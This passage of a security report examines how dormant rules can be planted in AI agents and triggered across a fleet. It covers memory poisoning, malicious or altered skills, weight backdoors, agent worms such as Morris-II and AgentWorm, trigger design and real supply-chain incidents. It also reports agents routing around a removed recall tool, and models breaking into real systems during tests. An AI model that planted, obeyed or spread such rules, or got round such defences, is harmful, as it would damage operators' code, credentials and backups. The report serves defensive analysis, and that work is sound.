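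Marlow's memory would hold far more than 50 sessions by August, so the lower range is probably more realistic. Even that range is a problem for a fleet that does thousands of tasks a day. With the prefilled memory, one of the five systems still produced the planted behaviour at least once in 45% of the task sequences. But these activations would be scattered over weeks as related requests came in. For 110 agents to switch on one Tuesday, something would have to give them all the same related request.

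OpenClaw uses both designs, so a malicious line would be much more dangerous in its file of long-term facts than in its daily notes, where the agent would see the line only if it were retrieved ahead of other entries.

Some agents also store records of tasks that went well and imitate them later. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted 10 fake records among 100 genuine ones. The fakes recommended shortcuts such as skipping a validation step. For 12 ordinary data-analysis requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were fake. A few planted records can evidently make up a large share of what an agent retrieves if they resemble common requests closely enough.

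The experiment counted what the agent retrieved but did not measure how often it then took the shortcut. The 12 requests were written by hand. The planting also relied on the agent running code it found in a documentation file, which is a more urgent problem than the agent's memory.

### Extensions that change after approval

An operator normally approves an extension once, but the agent keeps reading the extension's text for as long as the extension is in use. A skill's instructions enter the model's context whenever the agent uses the skill. A tool server sends a description of each tool, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. Chu describes malicious servers that look legitimate to the agent and hide instructions in these descriptions, which the person who approved the tool may never see.

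A rug pull can therefore plant a dormant rule as well as cause immediate harm. If, in June, the maintainer of Marlow's release skill, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account, adds a rule to its text that takes effect in August, the agents acquire it through a routine update. Matsuoka cites malicious skills that people have published openly.

The agent can also make the change itself. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents were able to revise their own skills and did so in 66% to 81% of the attacks aimed at skills, depending on the planted content. The skill then contained an outsider's text even though its publisher had done nothing wrong. False facts also lost less of their effect over time in a skill than in the conversation history. Over 20 interactions, their success rate fell from 68.5% to 63.1% in a skill and from 62.7% to 40.7% in the history.

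Defences here are less developed. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no defence against attacks that build up across sessions and target the shared ecosystem of tools and packages. As a partial remedy, the harness can keep a fingerprint of the approved text and ask for approval again when the text changes. This works for a skill stored on Marlow's own machines, but less well for a remote tool server, whose operator can change what a tool does without changing its description.

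### How stored rules differ from weight backdoors

| | Weight backdoor | Implant in memory or retrieved documents | Implant in an extension or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can plant it | Anyone who trains, fine-tunes, edits or swaps the model, or who poisons its training data | Anyone whose text the agent reads and might save | The maintainer, anyone who controls the updates, or an agent that edits its own skills |
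| How it reaches many agents | Copies of the model and models derived from it | A shared memory, or one document that many agents read | A shared folder, public registry or common update |
| Does clearing memory remove it? | No | Yes, if every copy and the source document go too | No |
| Does replacing the model remove it? | Yes, if the replacement is clean | No | No |
| Evidence it leaves | No readable rule; sometimes unusual patterns in the weights, or a file that differs from the developer's | A readable note, and a record of when the agent saved and retrieved it if the harness keeps one | Changed files or descriptions, and a version history if someone kept it |

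A stored rule is far easier to plant than a backdoor in the model's weights, and usually easier to read. Agents can also pass a stored rule to each other, much as the laboratory worms Morris-II and AgentWorm spread hostile text between agents.

The conditions on clearing memory are needed because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may copy the planted text into a new note about what it did. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. An agent can also pick up the rule again from its original source. When Leong removed the tool for recalling notes, some models searched the document store instead, found the original file and followed it.

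Replacing the model can make an agent more vulnerable. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 sent the email to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all 10. A note that one model had ignored for months could therefore take effect after a routine upgrade. However, Leong has not demonstrated that a note can pass from one model to another through a shared memory.

Some settings bundled with a model are easy to overlook. For example, a downloaded model usually includes a template that formats the prompt before the model processes it. Matsuoka notes that a clean-up has to cover such files as well as the weights.

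A stored rule may also leave traces in the agent's behaviour. Leong's *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (2026) reports that successful attacks required the agent to recall a fact from memory before sending an email, and proposes this order of tool calls as a warning sign. The log shows this order only if recall is a separate tool call, so the sign is missing when the harness loads the memory file automatically at the start.

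### Limiting what gets written, and recording where it came from

The simplest defence is a plain instruction not to form memories from outside content, but its effect varies widely between models. When Pulipaka and colleagues added one, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none of the false memories in the conversational tests, while GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6%. An automatically refined instruction reduced the rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When the attacker adapted to that defence, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%.

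Warnings also seem to help mainly before the agent has saved anything. When Xu and colleagues had the harness label all stored notes as untrusted, overall attack success fell from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3-235B, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the improvement came from agents saving fewer hostile entries. The label rarely stopped them from acting on an entry they had already saved. The researchers also told agents they could inspect their notes and delete anything suspicious, but no agent deleted or corrected an entry over five rounds.

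Leong compared six defences on nine open-weight models, in 5,040 runs that included harmless controls. None stopped the agent from saving the rule, but the models were chosen partly because they saved it readily, so this part of the study tests what happens afterwards. The four filters did not change the attack success rate. Security instructions in the prompt failed to protect seven of the nine models. Removing the recall tool reduced the success rate to 0% for eight of the nine. In a separate set of cloud-hosted models, however, three got around the removal by using the document store in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Removing recall also takes away much of the benefit of giving an agent memory.

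A more direct approach is to check each write before it happens. Li and colleagues tested a monitor that reads incoming tool results and can block a proposed change to a memory or a skill. Across four models, it reduced attack success from 31.8% to 16.4%, compared with 21.4% for written instructions and 19.8% for a classifier that only labelled unsafe content. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter may pass records that become harmful only later or in combination, so some attacks can be expected to get through.

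A harness can remove the need for some of these judgements by limiting the routes into memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four such routes and nine weaknesses that make them exploitable. Marlow could, for instance, let agents save lessons from their own test results but hold anything taken from a web page until a person approves it. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of quarantine and a fixed list of permitted outside addresses, but they didn't test either.

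That requires the harness to know where each note came from. In *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents*, Ching-Yu Kao of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes experiments on agents doing financial tasks. Planted instructions lay dormant, then reliably influenced decisions when their condition was met, and the investigators often couldn't trace the instructions to a source. The account is preliminary and gives no figures, so it adds little to the evidence on how often such attacks work. But the difficulty of tracing the instructions is a good reason to record sources from the start.

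Srivastava and He propose that an agent should sign each experience it has actually completed and ignore unsigned ones, but they have not tested this. Signing should stop attacks like their own, in which an outsider inserts ready-made records. It would do much less against sleeper memory poisoning, where the agent reads a hostile document and writes the note itself, because the signature would be genuine. A signature only identifies who wrote a note, so Marlow would also need to know what the agent had been reading.

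The more useful record would link each note to the documents it came from, and the harness would enforce limits based on that link. A note from a web page might be allowed to explain how a library works but not to supply an address for sending files. Leong tried a narrower version on three models, stripping unapproved addresses from notes as the agent recalled them, and considers the result only a proof of concept. When an agent summarizes or rewrites a note, the new version also has to keep the link. Otherwise Marlow could delete everything marked with the supplier's web page and still miss the copies its own agents had made.

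## How could one signal switch a whole fleet?

A poisoned note in one agent's private memory endangers only what that agent can reach. To switch a fleet, an attacker needs many agents to hold the same rule and receive the trigger, and the damage must happen faster than the operator can respond. Matsuoka's "Order 66" analysis lists the conditions that must hold at the same time, then identifies which controls would stop every version of the attack.

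### Six conditions and three routes

Matsuoka treats each condition as a yes-or-no matter, and all six have to hold:

| Condition | Meaning | At Marlow Freight |
|---|---|---|
| Implant (*I*) | A hidden conditional rule is present | It is in the model, the release skill or the shared memory |
| Dormancy (*D*) | The rule survives until the trigger comes | It lasts from January to August |
| Trigger (*T*) | Something the agent observes activates the rule | The incident report |
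| Authority (*A*) | The harness lets the agent take a consequential action | 48 of the switched agents act without review |
| Reachable target (*W*) | Something valuable is within range of that action | Private code and backups |
| Failed recovery (*U*) | The operator can't contain or repair the damage in time | The agents can delete backups |

These conditions could all hold for a single agent. An attack on a fleet also needs a way to reach many agents, and there are three:

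- **Shared release.** A common model or skill brings the rule to every agent that uses it, and a later message brings the trigger.
- **Later seeding.** Clean agents acquire the rule after deployment, from shared memory, settings or retrieved documents, and a later message brings the trigger.
- **Spread between agents.** An agent that carries the rule passes it to others, as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine.

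In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

$$
\text{fleet attack} = C \land \bigl[(R_I \land R_T) \lor (R_S \land R_T) \lor R_P\bigr], \qquad C = I \land D \land T \land A \land W \land U
$$

*R<sub>I</sub>* is true if the infected release reaches enough agents to cause the damage in question. The same test applies to the later seeding (*R<sub>S</sub>*), the trigger (*R<sub>T</sub>*) and the spread between agents (*R<sub>P</sub>*). None of the letters is a probability.

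### Which controls block every route?

Making any one of the six core conditions false stops the attack on all three routes. If the defender can't guarantee that, the alternative is to block the routes themselves, and the formula allows two minimal ways of doing it:

- keep the trigger from reaching the fleet, and stop spread between agents;
- secure the shared releases, control every lasting write to memory and settings, and stop spread between agents.

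Both sets of controls include blocking the spread between agents because that route works on its own. The other two routes need the trigger to arrive, so the defender can either block the trigger or close each source of the rule separately. Leaving out any control from either set reopens a route. For example, scanning a model before installation does not stop a rule from entering shared memory later.

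The shorter set seems to take less effort, though that depends on the kind of trigger. If the trigger is a date, there is no message to intercept, because the agent normally gets the date from the harness or operating system. Trigger words that users type in their ordinary work are nearly as hard to block.

The six core conditions also differ in how well a defender can rule them out. For *I*, *D* or *T*, the defender has to find a hidden rule or be confident that none exists. *A* and *W* are questions of permission, which software outside the model can settle without knowing the rule. Matsuoka therefore puts most weight on external permission checks and protected backups. The checks only work if every action passes through them, and backups only help with some kinds of damage. Marlow could restore deleted code from a protected copy, but it could not retrieve code already sent to an outside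 address.

Matsuoka compares four kinds of deployment, and all three routes are open only in a fleet with shared memory, broad tools and common credentials.

### When agents infect each other

Spread between agents needs separate treatment because it can grow. Matsuoka describes it with a matrix in which each entry is the average number of new agents of one class that a single carrier of another (or the same) class infects before someone removes it. The example has two classes: networked agents, which write to shared stores and send messages, and more isolated agents, which still read some of what the networked ones produce. Rows are the class doing the infecting and columns the class it infects, with networked agents first:

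$$
B_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
B_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}
$$

In this invented example, 100 networked carriers infect an average of 75 more networked agents and 40 isolated ones before controls. Those 115 agents then infect about 126 more. After controls, 100 networked carriers infect 43 agents, which then infect about 17 more.

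The spectral radius, written *ρ*, is the factor by which each generation multiplies once the mix of the two classes has settled. For a matrix with entries *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, none of them negative, it is:

$$
\rho = \frac{(a+d) + \sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4bc}}{2}
$$

This gives 1.092 before controls and 0.381 after. Above 1 the early spread keeps growing on average, and below 1 it dies out.

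What makes the example useful is that neither class could sustain the spread alone. A networked carrier infects only 0.75 of its own kind on average, and an isolated one 0.45, so a security team that examined each class separately would conclude that both were safe. The growth comes from the loop between them. When *a* and *d* are both below 1, the spread grows exactly when

$$
bc > (1-a)(1-d)
$$

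Before controls, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. Marlow could make the left side smaller than the right by cutting only the isolated-to-networked flow, from 0.55 to 0.34, without bringing every entry close to zero.

Nobody has measured such a matrix for a real fleet. Each entry combines how often agents are in contact, how long a carrier stays active, and how often the hostile text arrives, works and lasts. The calculation also assumes that carriers act independently and that plenty of uninfected agents remain, which can only be roughly true early in the spread. The matrix doesn't cover a shared release or a broadcast trigger, because either one reaches every agent from a single source.

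### What two laboratory worms did

The Morris-II worm was an early test of this kind of spread. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built email assistants that save incoming mail and consult it when drafting new messages. A hostile email carrying the worm made the assistant copy the email's instructions into the draft, along with private information from the mailbox. If the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant would save it too.

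The researchers used 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant consulted 20 saved emails at a time, about one in five replies or expanded drafts contained both the instructions and private information. From this, they estimated one newly infected assistant for every five emails. But they had put the hostile email into each mailbox themselves, and the estimate assumes that people send the drafts.

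In a separate test, the text passed through a chain of 20 mailboxes. It copied itself and leaked information more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step, after which the rate fell. Results varied widely by model. At the last step, the rate was near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. The test assumed that each assistant had already retrieved the hostile email, so it measured only how well the text survived copying. A detector that looked for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output caught every worm in the researchers' test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean cases.

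Morris-II leaks information as it spreads, and its author plays no part after launch. The attack in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fleet that someone could direct. The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a closed network. The attack got an agent to add hostile text to its own startup instructions. After a restart, the agent carried out the planted action, and it passed the text on in later conversations. A trial counted as a success only if all three steps worked.

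The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Retrying helped the attacker. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the first succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of the time. Delivery through a malicious skill worked best, at 82%, but the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so this figure doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a skill onto someone's machine.

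In all 90 further trials, the text was still in the startup file after five restarts. The researchers also ran the worm through chains of up to five agents. It travelled an average of 4.8 steps by skill and 4.1 by web page, but only 3.0 when agents passed it on in their own words, because the wording became vaguer with each retelling.

AgentWorm's success rate was zero with OpenClaw's sandbox on, because the agent's changes to its startup file existed only in a temporary container that disappeared when the session ended. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. Written warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%.

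Restricting shell commands stopped all the planted commands from running, but the hostile text still entered the startup file in 75% of trials because the restriction did not cover the tool that agents used to write to the file. Agents passed the text on in 70% of trials, about as often as with no defence. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". An operator who saw only the blocked commands might think the problem was solved while the fleet filled up with dormant copies, which could act as soon as someone loosened the restriction.

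None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could read had the sandbox on. Only 14 came from active deployments, so this is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of private ones. The researchers also projected how the worm would spread through 40,000 agents if each met five others per round. With the most compliant model, it would reach nearly all of them in seven or eight rounds. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes that every agent is equally connected and equally vulnerable. The researchers expect real spread to be slower.

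A fleet that mixes agent frameworks would not necessarily be safe. An adapted version of AgentWorm succeeded in 57% of trials on a separately developed framework, Hermes Agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that crosses between different agent frameworks through the files they save.

### Channels that fleets already share

One version of AgentWorm planted an instruction for the agent to fetch commands from an outside address at every startup, so whoever controlled the address could change the objective later. Many fleets have a legitimate channel that works in much the same way.

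Software updates are the familiar example of a signal that can reach a whole fleet. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), lists the update channel as the place where a supply-chain compromise persists. An update can install a dormant rule or carry the trigger for one that is already there. But updates usually leave a version number behind, and a careful operator can test them on a few machines first.

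Agents that regularly fetch remote instructions skip that step. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, spread as an OpenClaw skill. The skill had each agent add a periodic task to download an instruction file from Moltbook's website and follow it. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison warned that this was safe only if the site's owner stayed honest and nobody else broke in.

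At first the agents fetched the file every few hours. In early February the site edited the file to make them fetch it every 30 minutes. If the agents' fetch times are evenly spread, a new instruction reaches half of the running agents within 15 minutes and all of them within 30.

The site's ordinary edits provide some evidence of what happens next. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts by about 120,000 agents over 40 days, and compared the agents' activity before and after six changes to the site's instruction files. They concluded that explicit steps and hard limits changed behaviour quickly, whereas general advice had little effect. The individual results need some care:

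- When the site limited what new agents could do, their average number of actions on the first day fell by 88%. A website can enforce such a limit on its own servers, so the drop doesn't show that agents obeyed the text.
- When the instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum, daily posts of that kind fell by 83%. Their share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, however, so most of the decline was a general fall in posting.
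- When a rewritten checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. This is the most relevant case, but there were only four days of data afterwards, and posting had more than doubled after another change a few days earlier.
- A limit on comments had no visible effect.

The study is good evidence that a large number of agents, with many different owners, took instructions from one file. It is weaker evidence about how many of them would follow a particular new order. A model that would post less when asked might still refuse to delete its owner's files.

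The line that tells an agent to fetch the file is visible, unlike an implant, and the owner chose to install the skill. But the owner can't see what the file will contain next month. Someone who controls the file doesn't need a secret trigger or a rule hidden in advance, so this is an easier way to switch a fleet than most of the laboratory methods. Marlow could block it by having its agents use a saved, approved copy of any remote instructions.

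The same periodic task can also feed false information to a fleet. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw agents on a private replica of Moltbook. Each agent read posts in the background in the same session it used to talk with its user, who by default did not see that reading. The misleading posts contained no commands, only false claims that other users seemed to support. In a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, they reached long-term memory in up to 91% of cases and affected later sessions in up to 76%. OpenClaw's developers have since discussed a partial fix.

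### Why would an attacker wait?

An attacker who can already control an agent could use it immediately, so waiting makes sense only if the delay brings something worth the risk of losing access.

Dormancy mainly helps an attacker reach more machines. A malicious skill that acts on its first day may be on a few dozen machines, and the first victim to investigate can warn everyone else. If it waits, it can collect installations for months and then act on all of them before a warning circulates. The agents may also gain more access and autonomy in the meantime, as owners grow used to them and add credentials or remove approval steps. Matsuoka notes that a weight backdoor can exploit permissions that an operator adds years later.

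Delay also makes the attack harder to recognize, because the text that plants a rule and the message that triggers it can each look harmless. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar warning from Palo Alto Networks that hostile instructions could enter OpenClaw's memory as innocent-looking fragments, which the agent later puts together.

Against this, installed agents don't stay as they are. Operators replace models, clear memories, rebuild machines and drop skills they no longer use. A small calculation shows how this limits the value of patience. Suppose, with invented figures, that a malicious skill gains 1,000 agents a month and loses 10% of those it already has. After *t* months the number of agents is:

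$$
N_t = \frac{1000}{0.10}\bigl(1 - 0.90^{t}\bigr)
$$

That makes about 4,700 agents after six months, 7,200 after a year and 9,200 after two years, and the total can never exceed 10,000. If there is also a 5% chance each month that somebody discovers the rule and removes it everywhere, the expected number of agents still available peaks at about 3,900 in the eleventh month and falls to 2,700 by the end of the second year. Other figures would move the peak, but as long as growth levels off and discovery remains possible, waiting longer will eventually reduce the expected number.

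Another weak point is that a stranger who discovers the trigger can use it too. Matsuoka compares a known backdoor trigger in a popular model to a vulnerability shared by every copy, some of which will stay in use after the developer withdraws the model.

The strongest argument against keeping compromised agents dormant is that attackers have simpler options. Ordinary prompt injection, for example, needs no implant. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that used a language model to plan attacks on a laboratory network. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines, with no dormant rule on any of them. The network was deliberately vulnerable, but many real attackers also look for badly protected targets. An attacker who wants passwords or money can start stealing them as soon as an agent is compromised. A long dormancy mainly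 suits an attacker who wants many agents to act together at a chosen moment, for instance to disrupt a company or a country during a crisis.

### Accidental activation across a large fleet

While the attacker waits, the rule must not go off by itself, and in a large fleet this is a very demanding requirement. Take an invented fleet of 100,000 agents, each making 1,000 calls to its model a day:

$$
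100{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000{,}000 \text{ calls a day}
$$

An accidental-activation rate of 0.3% per call sounds low. It would mean:

$$
100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.003 = 300{,}000 \text{ accidental activations a day}
$$

Limiting activations to an average of one a day would require a rate of 1 in 100 million, which would still produce about 180 activations over a six-month dormancy. For an even chance of no activations in that time, the attacker would need a rate of roughly 1 in 26 billion.

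For comparison, Back-Reveal's triggers of two or three ordinary words had measured accidental activation rates below 0.3%. The rates could be far lower than that, and the test requests may not resemble a real fleet's traffic. Still, a rate that looks low in a paper can be too high for an attacker who wants to hide in 100,000 agents.

Not every accidental activation would expose the rule. Some would happen in agents that lack the necessary permissions, and others would look like the odd mistakes agents already make. But the attacker can't choose where they happen, and a single engineer investigating one with a good log might discover the rule.

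A long random string would almost never occur by chance, but the attacker has to send it to every agent, which gives defenders a message to find. Ordinary words reach agents without the attacker sending them, so they also appear before the attacker wants the agents to switch. A date largely avoids both problems, though the attacker has to set it in advance and can't bring it forward.

Neither side can easily find out how low the rate is. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials without the trigger and sees no activation. The true rate *p* may still be above zero, since the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

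$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

If 2,000 clean trials produce no activations, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 150,000 activations a day in the large fleet. Zeng and colleagues ran a test of about that size on Nemotron. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million clean trials without an activation, all similar to the fleet's real work.

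By the same rule, Marlow's roughly 650,000 quiet tasks put the upper limit near 1 in 217,000. At 5,000 tasks a day, that still allows one accidental activation every 43 working days. Even this limit assumes that the tasks are independent and that the staff would have noticed an activation. Fifty tasks in which agents read the same document on the same morning provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated tasks.

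## Which parts of this have happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have met most of the six conditions for a fleet attack in real incidents, but never all six in the same incident. The rarest condition in the public record is a rule that stays dormant until a trigger activates it.

| Incident | Hidden rule | Did it wait? | Authority and damage | Route to many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | No, an edit to the live prompt | No | Public replies only | One central prompt |
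| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes, in an official extension | No condition reported | No damage, because the code failed | Shared release |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | No, malware called on clean agents | No | Agents searched private files | Shared release |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Yes, in startup settings | Until the next session | Stolen credentials | Packages, then copying between projects |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | None reported in an agent | No | Exposed credentials | Extension update |
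| Miasma, June 2026 | Yes, in project settings | Until someone opened the project | Program to steal credentials | Shared source code |

### A destructive instruction in an official release

Amazon Q Developer is an AWS coding assistant that runs as an extension inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an attacker added malicious code to the extension's public repository, using a build-system access token that had broader permissions than it needed. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. According to Matsuoka, the code contained instructions for the agent to carry out a destructive "cleanup" of local files and cloud resources.

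The code contained a syntax error and never ran. AWS released a clean version and asked users to remove the old one, because installed copies still contained the malicious code.

The attacker had therefore put a hidden instruction into a trusted release that many agents shared. What happened after that is unknown. Some agents might have refused, and others might have lacked permission to delete anything important. Neither account mentions a trigger that the instruction was supposed to wait for, so it was probably not meant as a sleeper. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reports that the attacker intended it as a warning about Amazon's security.

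TechRepublic also reports that the code had been available for almost a week before Amazon acknowledged it. The syntax error had accidentally made the code something like dormant. Nothing happened on users' machines, so they had little reason to investigate.

### Malware that put clean agents to work

Nx is a set of tools for building software. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that they had stolen the project's publishing token. The packages normally had about 6 million installs a week, and the malicious versions were available for about four hours. On each machine, the malware collected passwords and tokens, then tried to use any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q agent it found to look for other sensitive files.

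The malware retasked these agents by giving them an objective when it started them. Nothing had been planted in them beforehand, and they had not been dormant.

The attack also produced rare field data on how different deployed agents respond to a hostile request. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about half the victims had at least one of the three agents. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Other agents lacked credit or valid credentials, or searched only Nx's own folder. The agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files they took contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. Ordinary code caused most of the damage, exposing the secrets of more than 1,700 users.

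Laboratory success rates above 90% come from agents that were working properly, so they probably overestimate what one signal could do across thousands of separately owned machines. Marlow's agents are more alike, which would help an attacker. An implant added during training might also avoid the refusals.

The failed-recovery condition also held for a while. The malware published the data it stole on GitHub, a code-hosting site. GitHub removed the data, but more than 24 hours later almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's sample still worked. In a second phase, the attackers used leaked tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

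### Settings that run when the agent starts

In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud reached about 323 npm packages, according to Matsuoka. On an infected machine, it changed the settings of the coding agent Claude Code and the editor VS Code so that its credential-stealing program ran again whenever a developer started a session or opened the project. It then looked for other projects on the machine and copied the same settings into them.

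A related worm, Miasma, reached Microsoft on 5 June. Kurmi (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that someone used a contributor's compromised account to add five files to one of the company's source repositories. One was a program for stealing credentials, and the other four were settings for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, the AI code editor Cursor, and VS Code. Downloading the repository was safe, but opening it in any of these tools could start the program.

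Only the Cursor file fits a strict definition of an implant in an agent. It contained an instruction to the model, disguised as a normal set-up step, which the model could in principle have refused. In the other three tools, the software ran the program without involving the model, as with a logic bomb, so better judgement in the model would not have helped. The harness would have needed to require the developer's approval before running anything that came with the project.

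That day GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi documents the malicious change in only one of them, although NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a security vendor's summary, counts all 73 as affected by the attack. The shutdown also removed an official tool for deploying software to Microsoft's cloud, and more than 20 developers reported that their own release systems had stopped working.

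The same contributor's account had appeared in an earlier attack on 19 May. Kurmi offers three explanations: nobody had fully replaced the stolen credentials, the worm had stolen new ones, or someone had faked the author's name. Either of the first two would mean the earlier clean-up had failed.

Both worms stayed dormant only until a developer did something developers do every day. The delay was a side effect of where the attackers had put the files, and neither worm had a later signal to make all its copies act together.

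Ordinary malware has included destructive code triggered by much more specific conditions. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm from November 2025, could wipe a user's files if it failed both to spread and to send out stolen data. It affected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, though Matsuoka notes there is no evidence that every infection reached the wiping stage. According to NSFOCUS, the Miasma malware leaves a decoy access token on the machine and deletes the user's files if someone cancels the token.

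Miasma's trigger is a normal step in cleaning up after an attack. If Marlow found such a token, its staff would need to isolate the machine and stop the malware before cancelling anything. NSFOCUS also describes infected machines taking commands through GitHub. This gave the attackers a working way to send new orders to many computers at once, although the orders went to malware rather than to a hidden rule in an agent.

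### Honest until the next update

Nx Console, an established editor extension from the makers of Nx, became malicious in a single update on 18 May 2026. Hsu's *Postmortem* traces this to a malicious package installed on one contributor's computer seven days earlier. The bad version was available for 39 minutes, and the company told anyone who installed it in that time to treat their machine as compromised.

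This is a rug pull. Users could not tell from the earlier versions' good record who would control the next one. The attackers may have had access to the contributor's machine for up to a week, but the extension itself had no dormant phase.

In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Because one prompt governed all those replies, the edit needed no implant or trigger. The incident is good evidence that a small change in a shared component can reach every user quickly, but the chatbot could only post text.

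In 2026, some AI models left cybersecurity tests and broke into real systems. They were still pursuing the hacking tasks their testers had openly given them, so these were not cases of dormant agents switching objectives either.

### Waiting rules in public skills

The best evidence of hidden rules that stay dormant until triggered comes from public skill registries. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They first screened the code and written instructions, and flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious. They then ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container, with fake credentials as bait. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, all of which the registries later removed.

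The 157 malicious skills came from far fewer attackers, since one publisher was responsible for 54.1% of them, mostly imitations of well-known brands. Most of the skills were built to steal data. Of the flaws the researchers labelled, 84.2% were in the skills' written instructions, where a scanner that checks only code would miss them.

Two skills stayed dormant until a particular codeword reached them through the agent's hook system, which runs extra commands at set points in its work. Another downloaded a second program only if it had administrator access on a production machine outside working hours. These are the closest public matches to the conditional rules researchers have built in laboratories. Liu and colleagues describe the two codeword skills in a single sentence and don't say what the skills did once active or how many people had installed them. The one-minute test presumably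 caught both because of some other behaviour, so a more carefully written skill could have passed.

The researchers also examined a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and classed 93.2% of the sample as containing dormant triggers that the test had not set off. The same rate across all 4,130 would mean about 3,850 skills, but I would treat that estimate with caution.

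None of the study's three categories was for ordinary skills that the first screening had flagged by mistake, although the same paper shows that another scanner constantly makes such mistakes. Many harmless programs also check which machine they are on before they act. The sample does show that a one-minute test can't rule out a longer wait, so the count of 157 is a minimum.

In 1.9% of cases in the sample, or about eight skills, the researchers found an attack that stored something in one session and ran it in a later one. These attacks used the same two-stage design as the memory experiments, but in skills that anyone could download.

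In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 81% of which came from two accounts. Most persuaded the agent or its user to install ordinary malware, but 12 attacked the agent itself. One of these added a startup command that made every later session fetch and run code from the attacker's address, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others tried to rewrite the agent's stated purpose, and the planted text told the agent to spread the new purpose to other agents. These two were attempts to retask agents outside the laboratory, though there is no evidence that the new purpose spread.

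*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 hidden malicious skills, some of which registered the agent with an outside command server. An attacker who got such a skill installed on many agents could send them all new orders.

### What does the absence of a full case show?

Matsuoka's review, which covers evidence up to 5 August 2026, found neither a full case nor any public forensic confirmation of a backdoor in a released model's weights. The separate incidents can't be combined into a full case, because all six conditions have to hold in the same case.

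How much the absence of a report should reassure anyone depends on the chance *d* that somebody would have found and published a real case. If false reports are ignored, the odds that a case exists change as follows:

$$
\text{odds after no report} = (1-d) \times \text{odds before}
$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a fleet of deployed agents contains a dormant implant. The lack of any report should lower that estimate to about 2% if investigators had a 90% chance of exposing the implant, but only to about 18% if they had a 10% chance. These figures are invented, but the real chance of exposure must vary greatly with the kind of case.

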